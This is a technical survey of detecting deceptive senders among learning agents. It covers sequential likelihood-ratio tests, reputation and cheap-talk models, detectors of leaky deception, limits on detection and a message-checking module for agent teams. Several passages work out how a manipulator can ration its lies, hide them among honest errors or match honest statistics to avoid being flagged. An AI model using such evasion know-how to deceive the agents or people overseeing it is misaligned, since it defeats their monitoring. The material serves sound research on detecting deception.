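On the logarithmic scale, the thresholds are at 4.55 and −2.99. A manipulator's total reaches the upper one 95 percent of the time and the lower one 5 percent of the time, so its average final value is 0.95 × 4.55 − 0.05 × 2.99, or about 4.18. Dividing by the average rise of 0.106 nats per message gives about 40 messages. An honest sender's total falls by about 0.102 nats per message, and the test clears it after about 28 messages on average.

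These figures are slightly too low because the last message usually pushes the total past the threshold. This overshoot also brings the test's error rates below their targets. In one QuantEcon simulation, with targets of 5 percent false alarms and 10 percent misses, the actual rates were 1.2 and 2.2 percent.

By a normal approximation, a test with a fixed number of messages would need about 76 to achieve the same error rates. This agrees with TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, which says the sequential test usually reduces the sample size by a factor of roughly two to three.

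The forty messages it takes the receiver to flag the manipulator include about eight important questions, and the manipulator will have answered about five of those wrongly. If one wrong answer could wreck the robot, the receiver needs other protection in the meantime, such as checking important answers itself.

About 72 percent of the evidence comes from the important questions, although they make up only a fifth of the messages. If the receiver could test the sender on important questions alone, about 11 would be enough. When answers are hard to check, the receiver should therefore put most of its effort into checking the important ones.

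### Strong and weak evidence

Wald's test can be much faster when the two kinds of behaviour differ more. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) used it to find computers that were probing a network for vulnerable servers. Many of a scanner's connection attempts fail because it tries addresses without information about which are in use. The proportion of attempts that failed separated scanners from ordinary visitors, but the number of failures did not, partly because some scanners work far faster than others. At one of the two sites studied, about 99.5 percent of the hosts already known to be bad had contacted only inactive addresses.

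The test typically caught a scanner after four or five attempts. To see why so few are enough, suppose a scanner's attempts fail 80 percent of the time and an ordinary visitor's fail 20 percent of the time. Each failure then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and four in a row multiply to 256, well past a threshold of 95. Unlike a scanner, which can hardly avoid failing, a manipulative sender can choose when to be accurate.

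A subtler manipulator behaves more like an honest sender, so the test needs more messages to tell them apart. Suppose the manipulator is right 85 percent of the time on routine questions and 60 percent on important ones, halfway between the original manipulator and the honest sender. Its overall accuracy is still 80 percent, but the average evidence falls to 0.028 nats a message, and the test needs about 150 messages, nearly four times as many as for the original manipulator.

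Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, found the same relationship in simulated grid soccer. They had an attacking player follow its expected policy most of the time and a more timid policy for a fraction ε of the time, then multiplied likelihood ratios over its moves. Detection time grew in proportion to 1/ε², so a player that deviated a tenth as often took about a hundred times as long to detect. All of these senders have fixed habits, and one that adjusts its lies to the test is even harder to detect.

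### When manipulators are rare

A detector that flags 95 percent of manipulators and only 5 percent of honest senders can still be wrong about most of the senders it flags when manipulators are rare. If 10 of 1,000 senders are manipulators, it flags 9.5 manipulators and 49.5 honest senders on average, so only about 16 percent of its flags are correct.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through a more extreme case. A small computer installation might produce a million log records a day, of which about 20 come from intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusive record, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 leaves a third of its alarms false. At one in 1,000, only about 2 percent of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them. Improving the hit rate makes little difference here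 because the false-alarm rate limits the detector.

That calculation judges each record separately. A receiver that keeps a running total for each sender is better off, because more messages can compensate for rarity fairly cheaply. The following table applies Wald's test to the 1,000 senders, with misses held at 5 percent:

| False-alarm rate | Average messages to flag a manipulator | Manipulators flagged | Honest senders flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
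|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 1% | 40 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 91% |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of fifty takes only 35 more messages, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the threshold. A receiver could set a stricter limit, at most a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging even one of the 1,000 senders. Gauthier and colleagues' rule for monitoring many agents at once would set the threshold at 1,000/0.01, or 100,000, which takes about 110 messages to reach.

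*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* deals with the same problem among computer users, few of whom are hackers. Acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detection system useless, so the paper proposes policies that wait before responding. In the example of 1,000 senders, an alarm from the first detector has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19 and raises the probability of manipulation to 16 percent. A second alarm, if independent of the first, raises it to 78 percent.

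### When to exclude a sender

Whether 16 or 78 percent is enough to exclude a sender depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the sender is a manipulator, *C*_FA the cost of excluding an honest sender, and *C*_M the cost of keeping a manipulator. Excluding the sender has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_FA, and keeping it has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_M. Exclusion is therefore cheaper when

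*p*/(1 − *p*) > *C*_FA/*C*_M.

The receiver should exclude the sender when the odds of manipulation exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. This is a case of the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

Following the rule can mean excluding senders that are probably honest. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the receiver should exclude any sender whose odds of manipulation exceed 1 to 20. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, two wrong answers to important questions are enough, since they raise the odds to 9 to 99. The probability that the sender is honest is still about 92 percent. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. If a false alarm does twice as much harm as a miss, the odds have to reach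 2 to 1, which takes a combined likelihood ratio of 198.

It is easy to miscalculate losses by measuring them from different starting points. Elkan criticises a well-known set of loan data that assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good borrower and 0 to refusing a bad one. The bank has the same cash after either refusal, so the two costs should be equal, and the profit from a good borrower should be counted under the decision to lend. A receiver could make the same mistake by counting the value of an honest sender's advice both as a loss from excluding the sender and as a gain from keeping the sender. This would double the apparent loss from a false alarm.

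The effect of excluding a manipulator also varies from question to question. In the example, the manipulator is right 90 percent of the time on routine questions, while the honest sender is right only 80 percent of the time. A receiver that replaces the manipulator with an honest sender will therefore get worse routine answers. It would do better to ignore the manipulator on important questions and keep listening on routine ones, at least while the manipulator's habits stay the same.

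The cost rule applies when the receiver must decide now. If it can wait, it also has to weigh the cost of another message, including the harm a manipulator may do in the meantime. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* shows that the best rule for such a decision-maker is a sequential probability ratio test. The receiver still uses two thresholds, but sets them from its costs and initial odds instead of from target error rates.

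### Known error rates

All of these calculations take the two senders' error rates as given, but the receiver usually has to estimate them, often from data without known correct answers. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) describes a standard model of people labelling data that gives each person a table of error probabilities. Combining the labels is straightforward if those tables are known, but in realistic cases they are unknown.

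The test suffers most when the receiver assumes the wrong accuracy for honest senders. Important questions may be harder, for example. Suppose an honest sender is right on 60 percent of important questions and 85 percent of routine ones, but the receiver assumes 80 percent for both. The evidence against this sender then drifts very slightly upwards, and the test will flag roughly 40 percent of such senders instead of 1 percent. The subtler manipulator above has exactly the same rates, so no record of right and wrong answers can separate the two, however long it is and even if it includes each question's importance. The receiver would need other evidence, such as whether the errors benefit the sender.

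Not knowing the manipulator's rates is a less serious problem. The receiver can list several possible manipulators, keep a running likelihood ratio for each, and average the ratios. If the correct manipulator is one of ten equally weighted candidates, the average is at least a tenth of its ratio. Averaging therefore loses at most 2.3 nats of evidence, which about 22 extra messages would make up in the example. Gauthier and colleagues tried this in a predator-and-prey simulation where the monitor didn't know how far the predator deviated from its normal behaviour, and detection time still grew as 1/ε². Their method does require knowing the normal policy.

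*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses a similar average to decide when to shut down a deployed system. Its test registers a maximum failure rate for a system that is not under attack and averages likelihood ratios over a range of rates above that maximum. The test would almost never catch the manipulator in the example if the receiver applied it to all of a sender's errors, because the manipulator's overall error rate is no higher than an honest sender's. It could work if the receiver applied it only to errors on important questions.

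### Independent messages

A dirty lens may cause five errors in a row. If all five are on important questions and the receiver treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds of manipulation by 3⁵, or 243, even though a single fault caused them all. Elkan notes that classifiers that assume independence tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, but often still rank cases correctly. A receiver with this problem can keep the ranking and choose its threshold by running the test on senders it already knows to be honest or manipulative.

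A better remedy is to calculate each likelihood ratio given all the earlier evidence. Suppose an honest sender that has just made an error on an important question has a 90 percent chance of getting the next one wrong, because its lens is still dirty, while the manipulator's chance is still 60 percent. The likelihood ratio of the second error is then 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, so the repeated error now counts in the sender's favour.

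With ratios of this kind, the limit on false alarms holds even if the observations are not independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance*, for example, requires only that the failure probability of an unattacked system stay below the registered maximum at every task, whatever happened earlier. But the test may need more observations to reach a decision. The proof that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average assumes that they are independent and come from an unchanging source, as *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) notes.

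### Learning the truth later

A receiver may never learn whether a message was true, whereas a failed network connection can be detected almost immediately. If a robot hears "the corridor is blocked" and takes another route, it does not discover that the corridor was clear. A manipulator that wants the corridor for itself can send that message many times without the receiver recording any of the lies. The receiver could expose them by occasionally checking a corridor that the sender calls blocked, though some of those trips would be wasted.

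If the receiver learned the truth only about routine questions, it could still tell the two senders in the example apart, but it would need about 114 routine messages. The only evidence would be that the manipulator is right 90 percent of the time and the honest sender 80 percent. That is a weak reason to exclude a sender, since a more accurate honest sender might have the same record as the manipulator.

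The outcome may also depend on the message. In the coordination game in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, a speaker earns credit for predicting failure when coordination fails. A pessimistic report could discourage the other players from cooperating and so cause the failure it predicted.

A receiver may consult other senders, but some of them may be dishonest too. Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, studied a standard sequential test that pools signals from several sensors to detect a change in the environment. When all the sensors are honest, the delay before detection grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. A single compromised sensor can make the delay grow in proportion to that time, in which case making false alarms ten times rarer makes detection about ten times slower.

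## Senders who hide lies among honest errors

In the calculations so far, every sender had a fixed error rate. But a manipulator that wants the receiver to keep listening has a reason to adjust its rate, ideally to one an honest sender might have. Economists have studied such senders since the 1980s, usually as financial advisers and company insiders, and their models apply fairly directly to learning agents.

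### Talk that costs nothing

*Signaling Games* (2007) contrasts a doctor who faces large penalties for misrepresenting her credentials with a friend who leaves a message, which takes very little effort and can have any content, whatever the friend knows. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that affect the sender and receiver only through what the receiver does next. Most messages between learning agents are close to cheap talk.

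Cheap talk can carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender that knows more than the receiver but wants a somewhat different decision. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth is in.

Suppose a robot knows how crowded a corridor is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. Its teammate wants an accurate estimate, but the robot wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. The teammate can't trust an exact figure, because the robot would gain by inflating it. The most informative equilibrium has just two messages, one for levels below 0.3 and one for levels above. The teammate then estimates 0.15 or 0.65. At a level of 0.3 the robot would like an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it never gains by sending the wrong message. If the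 robot wanted the estimate to be 0.25 too high, its messages would tell the teammate nothing about the crowding in any equilibrium.

The teammate in this example gets less detail from the robot, but it isn't fooled, because it knows exactly how the robot's interests differ from its own. A receiver has a harder problem when it doesn't know whether a sender is honest or manipulative.

### Credibility as something to spend

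Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a receiver that must decide whether to trust a sender with uncertain motives. A sender becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, so a manipulator also has a reason to be accurate. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, summarises the result by saying that the manipulator sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

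In Sobel's model the sender's information is exact, so an honest sender is never wrong. Suppose the receiver thinks a sender is honest with probability 0.9, and that a manipulator would lie half the time. A true message raises the probability of honesty to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.95, and a false message reduces it to zero.

The manipulator can therefore lie only once, and it will do so when the lie gains it more than staying credible would. This is most likely when a question is unusually important, or near the end of the collaboration, when credibility has little future value. A perfect record is less reassuring when the next message matters far more than all the earlier ones.

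### Noise as cover

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended the model to senders whose own information is noisy, so even an honest sender is sometimes wrong. In this model, opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

Klumpp (2006), in *Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders*, restates their set-up. An asset is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. An insider receives a private signal about the value, which is right with probability *p*, between one half and one. The insider makes a public announcement, the price reacts, and the insider trades before everyone learns the true value. The public doesn't know whether the insider is honest and always announces its signal, or is an opportunist and announces whatever earns it the most money.

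Let ρ be the public's probability that the insider is honest, and *q* the probability that an opportunist announces its true signal. The opportunist's announcement then turns out to be right with probability

π = *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*).

The last term covers the case where an opportunist lies about a mistaken signal and so tells the truth by accident. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5, π is 0.5. If ρ is 0.9, the public expects any announcement to be right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. An announcement of "1" therefore moves the price to about 0.77, and "0" moves it to about 0.23.

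An opportunist that has seen the signal "1" expects the asset to be worth 0.8 on average. If it announces "1", it can buy at 0.77 and expect a profit of 0.03 per unit. If it announces "0", it can buy at 0.23 and expect a profit of 0.57. The cost of the lie comes later, when the public learns the asset's value and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

after a right announcement, ρ becomes ρ*p* / [ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)π] = 0.72/0.77, or about 0.94;

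after a wrong announcement, ρ becomes ρ(1 − *p*) / [ρ(1 − *p*) + (1 − ρ)(1 − π)] = 0.18/0.23, or about 0.78.

After a lie proves false, the public still believes the insider is probably honest. If the opportunist keeps lying half the time, its next announcement of "1" can still move the price to about 0.73, so it can soon lie again. Two correct announcements are enough to repair the damage from a wrong one. When *p* is less than 1, the numerator ρ(1 − *p*) is never zero, so no number of wrong announcements can prove the insider is dishonest.

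Even though an opportunist is never fully found out, it has to limit how often it lies. If it lies half the time, it is wrong as often as it is right, and each pair of one right and one wrong announcement multiplies the odds that it is honest by 0.64. Its reputation soon becomes worthless, although it never reaches zero.

The opportunist also depends on honest insiders. With only one round, it would always lie, and an announcement would be right with probability 0.8ρ + 0.2(1 − ρ), which is better than a coin flip only if ρ is above one half. Klumpp makes the same point in general terms, and shows that truthful reporting can return when many informed traders make announcements, because no single announcement then moves the price much. Benabou and Laroque suggest restricting trading by insiders when truthfulness is hard to verify. This reduces the motive to lie, so it works even if nobody can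 detect the lies.

### How slow lying adds up

How much an opportunist gains by rationing its lies can be calculated with the sequential test from the previous section. Suppose honest senders are wrong 20 percent of the time, and a manipulator with equally good information adds enough lies to bring its error rate to 25 percent. If the receiver records only which messages were right, the average evidence per message is

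0.25 ln(0.25/0.20) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.80) ≈ 0.0074 nats.

The 95-to-1 threshold for flagging a sender is at about 4.55 nats. If the receiver never clears a sender and simply keeps watching, it needs about 620 messages. By then the manipulator has added about 31 falsehoods to those an honest sender would have produced. The same calculation for other rates gives:

| Manipulator's error rate | Evidence per message (nats) | Messages until flagged | Extra falsehoods by then |
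|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.0003 | 14,800 | 148 |
| 25% | 0.0074 | 620 | 31 |
| 30% | 0.028 | 160 | 16 |
| 40% | 0.105 | 44 | 9 |
| 60% | 0.38 | 12 | 5 |

A manipulator that lies less often does more total harm before it is detected, even though it does less harm per message. If it adds a small fraction ε of falsehoods, the evidence per message is roughly ε²/0.32. Detection time therefore grows as 1/ε² here too, so halving ε quadruples the detection time and doubles the total number of extra falsehoods.

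A sender can hide more lies in a longer record because the ordinary variation in the number of honest errors grows with the record's length. Over 44 messages, an honest sender makes about 9 errors, give or take 3, so nine extra errors stand out. Over 620 messages, an honest sender makes about 124 errors, give or take 10, so it takes about thirty extra errors to stand out as clearly. A sender can hide ten times as many lies in a record a hundred times as long, though they make up only a tenth as large a share of the messages.

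The slow liar needs time to do this harm. After 44 messages it has added only about two falsehoods, compared with nine for the manipulator that is wrong 40 percent of the time. If the team disbands after 100 messages, the faster liar will have done more damage, even though the receiver catches it. The table also counts all falsehoods equally, but a manipulator limited to a few will presumably save them for questions that matter.

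Detecting a sender that lies occasionally doesn't reveal which of its messages were lies. To raise its error rate from 20 to 25 percent, a sender has to misreport what it observed about 8 percent of the time, or 51 times in the 620 messages it sends before the receiver flags it. About 41 of those lies are false, and ten are true by accident because the sender's own information was wrong. The 620 messages contain about 154 errors in total, so any one error has only about a 27 percent chance of being a lie.

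The calculation assumes that the receiver tests for the sender's actual error rate. A test designed to catch manipulators that are wrong 40 percent of the time counts each error as 0.69 nats of evidence against the sender and each right answer as 0.29 nats in its favour. Under this test, the evidence favours a sender that is wrong 25 percent of the time by an average of about 0.04 nats per message. The test would flag that sender less than 14 percent of the time, however long the receiver watched. A receiver that expects manipulators to lie infrequently needs to include low error rates among the candidates whose likelihood ratios it averages.

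### Honest senders with a reputation to protect

Sobel, and later Benabou and Laroque, assumed that an honest sender always tells the truth. Morris dropped this assumption and found that an honest sender may lie to avoid looking manipulative.

In Morris's model, an adviser receives a signal about whether the true state is 0 or 1, and the signal is right with probability γ. A good adviser wants what the decision-maker wants, while a bad one always wants the decision to be as high as possible. In each of two rounds, the adviser reports, the decision-maker chooses, and everyone then learns the true state.

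In the second round the adviser no longer has a reason to protect its reputation, so a good adviser reports its signal and a bad one always reports 1. If the decision-maker thinks the adviser is good with probability λ, its best choice after hearing 1 is (1 − λ + λγ)/(2 − λ). With γ = 0.8, this is 0.8 for a fully trusted adviser, about 0.75 when λ is 0.9, and 0.6 when λ is 0.5. With no advice, the decision-maker would choose 0.5. An honest adviser with a poor reputation therefore has little influence when it has something important to report.

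In the first round, bad advisers report 1 more often than good ones, so reporting 1 lowers an adviser's reputation and reporting 0 raises it. A report of 1 lowers the adviser's reputation even when it proves correct, although being correct can change the size of the loss. A good adviser that cares enough about the second round may therefore report 0 after seeing a 1. If that concern is strong enough, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the reports carry no information and the decision-maker ignores them.

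Something similar could happen in a team of robots. If manipulative robots say corridors are blocked so that others will stay out, every honest report of a blockage will make its sender somewhat less credible. A robot trained to maximise the team's long-run reward could then learn to hold back true warnings. Morris describes two benefits that can offset this loss. Bad advisers give less biased advice when their reputation is at stake, and the decision-maker may learn which advisers are bad. Any of these effects can dominate, depending on the model's parameters.

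### When a detector gives a warning

In the models above, the receiver learns whether a message was true only after acting on it. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector that can warn the receiver beforehand. The sender knows a fact θ, which is 0 or 1, and sends a message *m*, also 0 or 1. Because the sender knows θ exactly, every false message is a lie. The detector raises an alarm with probability β (its power) if the message is false and α (its false-alarm rate) if the message is true. The receiver sees the message and whether there was an alarm, then guesses θ. The receiver gains if the guess is right, and the sender gains if it is wrong.

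If α and β are equal, an alarm carries no information and the game is ordinary cheap talk. A perfect detector catches every lie. Pawlick and colleagues analyze the cases between these two extremes.

Their example is a computer network with honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract intruders. The defender is the deceptive sender, and the attacker is the receiver. Real systems are normally busy and decoys are normally idle, but the defender can fake either appearance. The attacker wants to attack real systems and avoid decoys, and has a detector with a power of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3. The equilibrium depends on the share of decoys:

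| Share of decoys | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | Makes all systems look busy, or all idle | Attacks everything |
| 9–19% | Makes all systems look busy | Attacks everything |
| 19–67% | Disguises some systems at random | Trusts appearances unless there is an alarm |
| 67–83% | Makes all systems look idle | Attacks nothing |
| Above 83% | Makes all systems look busy, or all idle | Attacks nothing |

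Without a detector, the defender could make all the systems look busy or all look idle in equilibrium, whatever the share of decoys. Pawlick and Zhu (2017) explain in *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games* that evidence of deception forces the sender to be truthful about the more common type. When decoys make up between 9 and 19 percent of the systems, for example, the real systems look real and only the decoys are disguised. In the middle range, neither uniform appearance is an equilibrium with the detector.

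The detector helps the attacker little when decoys are rare, even though it catches nine out of ten disguised decoys. If 15 percent of systems are decoys, all of them disguised, an alarm raises the probability that a system is a decoy only to about 35 percent. The attacker gains enough from a real system that attacking is still the better choice, so it ignores the alarm.

In the middle range, the sender becomes partly honest. When 28 percent of the systems are decoys, the defender leaves about 47 percent of the decoys looking idle and disguises only 9 percent of the real systems. After an alarm, the attacker assumes the opposite of what it sees about 83 percent of the time. The sender never becomes completely honest, because the receiver would then believe every message and the sender could gain by lying.

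How honest the sender becomes depends on the detector. If the receiver loses the same amount from either kind of wrong guess, the share of true messages in the middle range is β/(α + β) when α + β is above 1, according to the formulas of Pawlick and colleagues. For the detector in the example, that is 75 percent. A more cautious detector, with a power of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, has the same gap of 0.6 between the two rates. But its α + β is below 1, so the share of true messages is (1 − β)/(2 − α − β), or 25 percent. The sender then lies most of the time, and the receiver takes this into account.

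This receiver is no better informed when the sender is more honest. It guesses right 75 percent of the time with either detector. A detector with a power of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 also has a gap of 0.6 between the two, but with it the receiver guesses right 80 percent of the time. The receiver therefore does best when the detector misses lies as often as it flags true messages. A designer who wants truthful messages for their own sake, perhaps so that other agents can use them, would prefer a more sensitive detector.

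A better detector can help the deceiver, in this case a defender who uses decoys. When 10 percent of the systems were decoys, the defender did best against the attacker with the most accurate detector of those compared. An attacker with a good detector sometimes doesn't attack, whereas one with a poor detector attacks everything, including all the real systems.

Honest errors limit how good a detector of this kind can be. Suppose it checks each message against the truth, and the sender's information is right 80 percent of the time. An honest report then fails the check 20 percent of the time, and a lie fails it 80 percent. If the sender's information were no better than a coin flip, honest reports and lies would both fail half the time and the check would be useless.

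### Where no test can work

If a manipulator produces every possible record with the same probability as an honest sender, no test on the record can tell them apart, however many messages the record contains. The likelihood ratio of every record is 1. Any test, including a neural network of any size, is a rule for deciding which records to flag, so it will flag the manipulator exactly as often as an honest sender.

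A near match also limits how well any test can detect manipulators. The test's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most √(*D*/2), where *D* is the average evidence in the whole record, in nats. For ten messages from the manipulator with a 25 percent error rate, *D* is about 0.074 and the limit is about 0.19. A test that flags 1 percent of honest senders can therefore catch at most about 20 percent of such manipulators in ten messages.

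These limits depend on what the receiver records. In the previous section, the manipulator that erred mostly on important questions matched an honest sender only as long as the receiver did not record which questions were important.

The receiver's average loss depends on how messages, facts and stakes vary together, so a manipulator that matched an honest noisy sender in this respect would do no more harm than the honest sender. A manipulator that does extra harm without leaving evidence must be using something that affects the receiver's loss but is missing from the record. This could be the importance of each question, or the true state of corridors that the receiver avoided because of a warning. The receiver can detect such a manipulator only by recording something new, such as what other senders report.

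### Misbehaviour on a shared channel

The same limit can prevent a receiver from telling which of several senders is misbehaving. *Communication with Adversarial Users* (Cai, Deppe and Sangwan, 2026) surveys what is possible when several users transmit at once over a shared medium, such as a radio frequency, and one of them may ignore the protocol. The receiver gets only the combined output.

Suppose two users each send a series of bits, and the receiver sees only whether each pair of bits matches. If either user chooses bits by flipping a coin, the output is equally random. The receiver then can't recover the honest user's message or tell from the output which user flipped the coin.

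A channel like this is spoofable, which roughly means that one user can misbehave in a way that makes two different messages from the other user look alike, and that the other user could have produced the same output by misbehaving itself. The receiver then can't tell what the honest user sent or who misbehaved. Cai and colleagues report that, for two users and codes that don't rely on randomness, both users can communicate at a positive rate if the channel isn't spoofable, with a guarantee that the receiver will either decode the honest message or identify the user who misbehaved. If the channel is spoofable, at least one user can't communicate with that guarantee.

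Detecting that somebody has interfered is easier than identifying who did. Detection fails only on channels where one user can replace the other's message with a counterfeit without leaving a trace, and every such channel is also spoofable. On all other channels, the receiver can detect attacks without reducing the communication rate, because the share of the transmission used for checking approaches zero as the transmission gets longer.

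These guarantees protect the honest user's message, but they don't reveal whether a well-formed message is true. A user could follow the protocol and still report a blocked corridor as clear. Another result in the survey comes closer to that problem. Several users report what they observed, some may lie, and the receiver wants to compute a quantity from the reports. The receiver can always either compute the quantity or identify a liar if and only if all the explanations it can't tell apart give the same value. For example, if two robots always see the same corridor and their reports differ, one of them must be lying, but it could be either one. These two explanations give opposite answers about the corridor, so the receiver can't settle the question from the reports.

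### Altered feedback in reinforcement learning

An adversary can also deceive a learning agent by altering the feedback from its environment. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) is about an adversary that first eavesdrops to learn how a system behaves. The adversary then takes control of the system and sends the agent false reports that match this behavior, so that everything appears normal.

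The agent has learned how much long-run reward to expect from each action in each state, but has no model of how the system moves between states. After each step, it compares the expected reward with the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it appears to have reached. It averages these differences for each state-action pair and declares an attack if any reliable average is too large.

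Even without an attack, the averages won't be exactly zero, because the agent's expectations are imperfect. If these are off by at most ε and future rewards carry a discount factor γ, the averages stay within (1 + γ)ε. The false reports also shift the averages, because the adversary's model of the system is imperfect. Let Φ be the smallest such shift over all states and actions. Rani and Franceschetti prove that their method can guarantee detection without false alarms, given enough observations, if and only if

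Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε.

For example, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the shift must exceed 1.9 units of reward. The smallest shift matters because the guarantee must hold whatever actions the agent takes. The agent's own errors can hide a shift, much as honest errors can hide a sender's lies.

If Φ is zero, the guarantee fails however well the agent has learned. Φ can be zero even when the adversary's model is imperfect. Suppose an action takes a robot to dock A 70 percent of the time and to dock B otherwise, and the two docks are worth the same to it. False reports that reverse these proportions would leave the average value unchanged. This detector tracks only value, so it would miss the reversal, though one that counted arrivals at each dock could detect it.

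When there is a shift to find, the agent can expose it by learning more, which reduces ε. The adversary can reduce the shift by eavesdropping for longer. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the training time the agent needs grows in proportion to the time the adversary has spent learning, and that no detection method can improve on this rate. If the adversary listens ten times as long, the agent must therefore train roughly ten times as long to remain secure.

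## Comparing a message with what the receiver expected

A receiver that never finds out whether a message was true can still compare it with a forecast. Suppose a robot reported from bay 3 of a warehouse a few seconds ago. Its teammate knows how fast the robot drives and can estimate where the next report will come from. If that report comes from the far end of the building, the teammate can tell that something is probably wrong without going there to look.

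The usual measure of the mismatch is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the message that arrived:

surprise = −ln P(*m* | history, the receiver's own observations).

A message forecast at a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11 nats, and one forecast at 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. The forecast describes honest behaviour, so it gives only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If a manipulator picked among *k* possible messages at random, the numerator would be 1/*k* for each of them, and the most surprising messages would also be the strongest evidence of manipulation. A manipulator that picks a believable lie causes much less surprise.

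### Two earlier filters

Researchers first tried using forecasts to detect attacks on single agents. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) describes an agent that predicts its next observation, then calculates its probability of taking each action given the predicted observation and given the real one. If the two sets of probabilities differ too much, the agent treats the real observation as an attack. It therefore ignores differences between the two observations that wouldn't change its behaviour.

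In 2021, Xue and colleagues proposed a filter that screens messages between agents without forecasting them. An anomaly detector gives each message a probability of needing repair, and a reconstructor replaces suspicious messages with estimates of the originals. In two versions of a hunting task, an attack on the messages cut the team's return by 40 and 33 percent, and the filter restored it to near its old level. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and retrained the attacker against it, returns fell again by about 30 and 20 percent. Training the filter against a population of attackers helped somewhat, raising the defended team's expected return in the harder version from 31.9 to 35.4.

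The anomaly detector's only input is the message itself, so it is unlikely to catch a message that looks normal but is wrong for the current situation, such as a genuine report from a minute ago. To catch that, it would also need information about what the sender should be reporting now.

### How Herald checks a message

Herald, a module that Hu and colleagues published in November 2026, makes this kind of forecast. It runs at each receiver in a team of trained agents and doesn't change their policies. The agents fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. At every step, each agent broadcasts a message with 33 fields: 32 learned variables, each with 32 possible values, and the sender's last action.

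A tracker, a recurrent neural network, keeps a running summary of what the receiver has heard. When a message arrives, a verifier uses this summary, the receiver's own current information, the sender's identity and the number of steps since the receiver last accepted a message from that sender to compute a reference distribution. This distribution gives a probability for every possible value of every field in the message.

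The verifier then measures the cross-entropy between the message and the reference distribution. Since each field of the message has one definite value, the cross-entropy is the surprise defined above. The verifier averages it over the 32 learned variables and calculates it separately for the action. It also computes the entropy of the reference distribution, which is the surprise an honest message would cause on average if the forecast were right. This entropy is higher when the forecast is less confident.

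A classifier uses the two surprises, the two entropies, the message and its context to produce a trust score between 0 and 1. The verifier adjusts this score using other messages that arrived at the same step. It gives more weight to relevant messages with high trust scores and caps how much any one message can contribute.

If the final score reaches a threshold (0.5 during training), Herald passes the message on unchanged. Otherwise it discards the contents and treats the message as lost. A predictor then supplies its own estimate, along with a confidence level that determines how much weight the receiver's policy gives to the estimate. Herald checks the message before the tracker updates its summary, because a false message in the summary would also distort later forecasts.

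### The same surprise from two forecasts

Hu and colleagues include the entropy because a message can be surprising merely because the receiver had little to go on. Suppose a robot could be in any of ten bays and reports that it is in bay 4. The table compares two forecasts that both gave this report a probability of 0.1:

| | Confident forecast | Vague forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.9 for bay 3, 0.1 for bay 4 | 0.1 for each of ten bays |
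| Surprise at "bay 4" (nats) | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.33 | 2.30 |
| Honest messages at least this surprising | 10% | 100% |
| Likelihood ratio for a manipulator that names a wrong but possible bay | 9 | 1 |

With the vague forecast, every report the robot could make has a surprise of 2.30, so a receiver that flagged anything above 2 would flag every honest message.

The last row assumes a manipulator that always names a wrong bay allowed by the forecast. Under the confident forecast, the true bay is 3 with probability 0.9, and the manipulator then says "bay 4". An honest robot says "bay 4" with probability 0.1, so the ratio is 9. Under the vague forecast, the manipulator has nine wrong bays to choose from and says "bay 4" with probability 0.1, as often as an honest robot does, so the ratio is 1.

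Subtracting the entropy from the surprise would sometimes be a mistake. A manipulator that always reports bay 4, because it wants everyone to believe that, produces a likelihood ratio of 10 under either forecast. The right weight for a forecast's vagueness depends on what manipulators do, which may be a good reason to let a trained classifier combine surprise and entropy, as Herald does.

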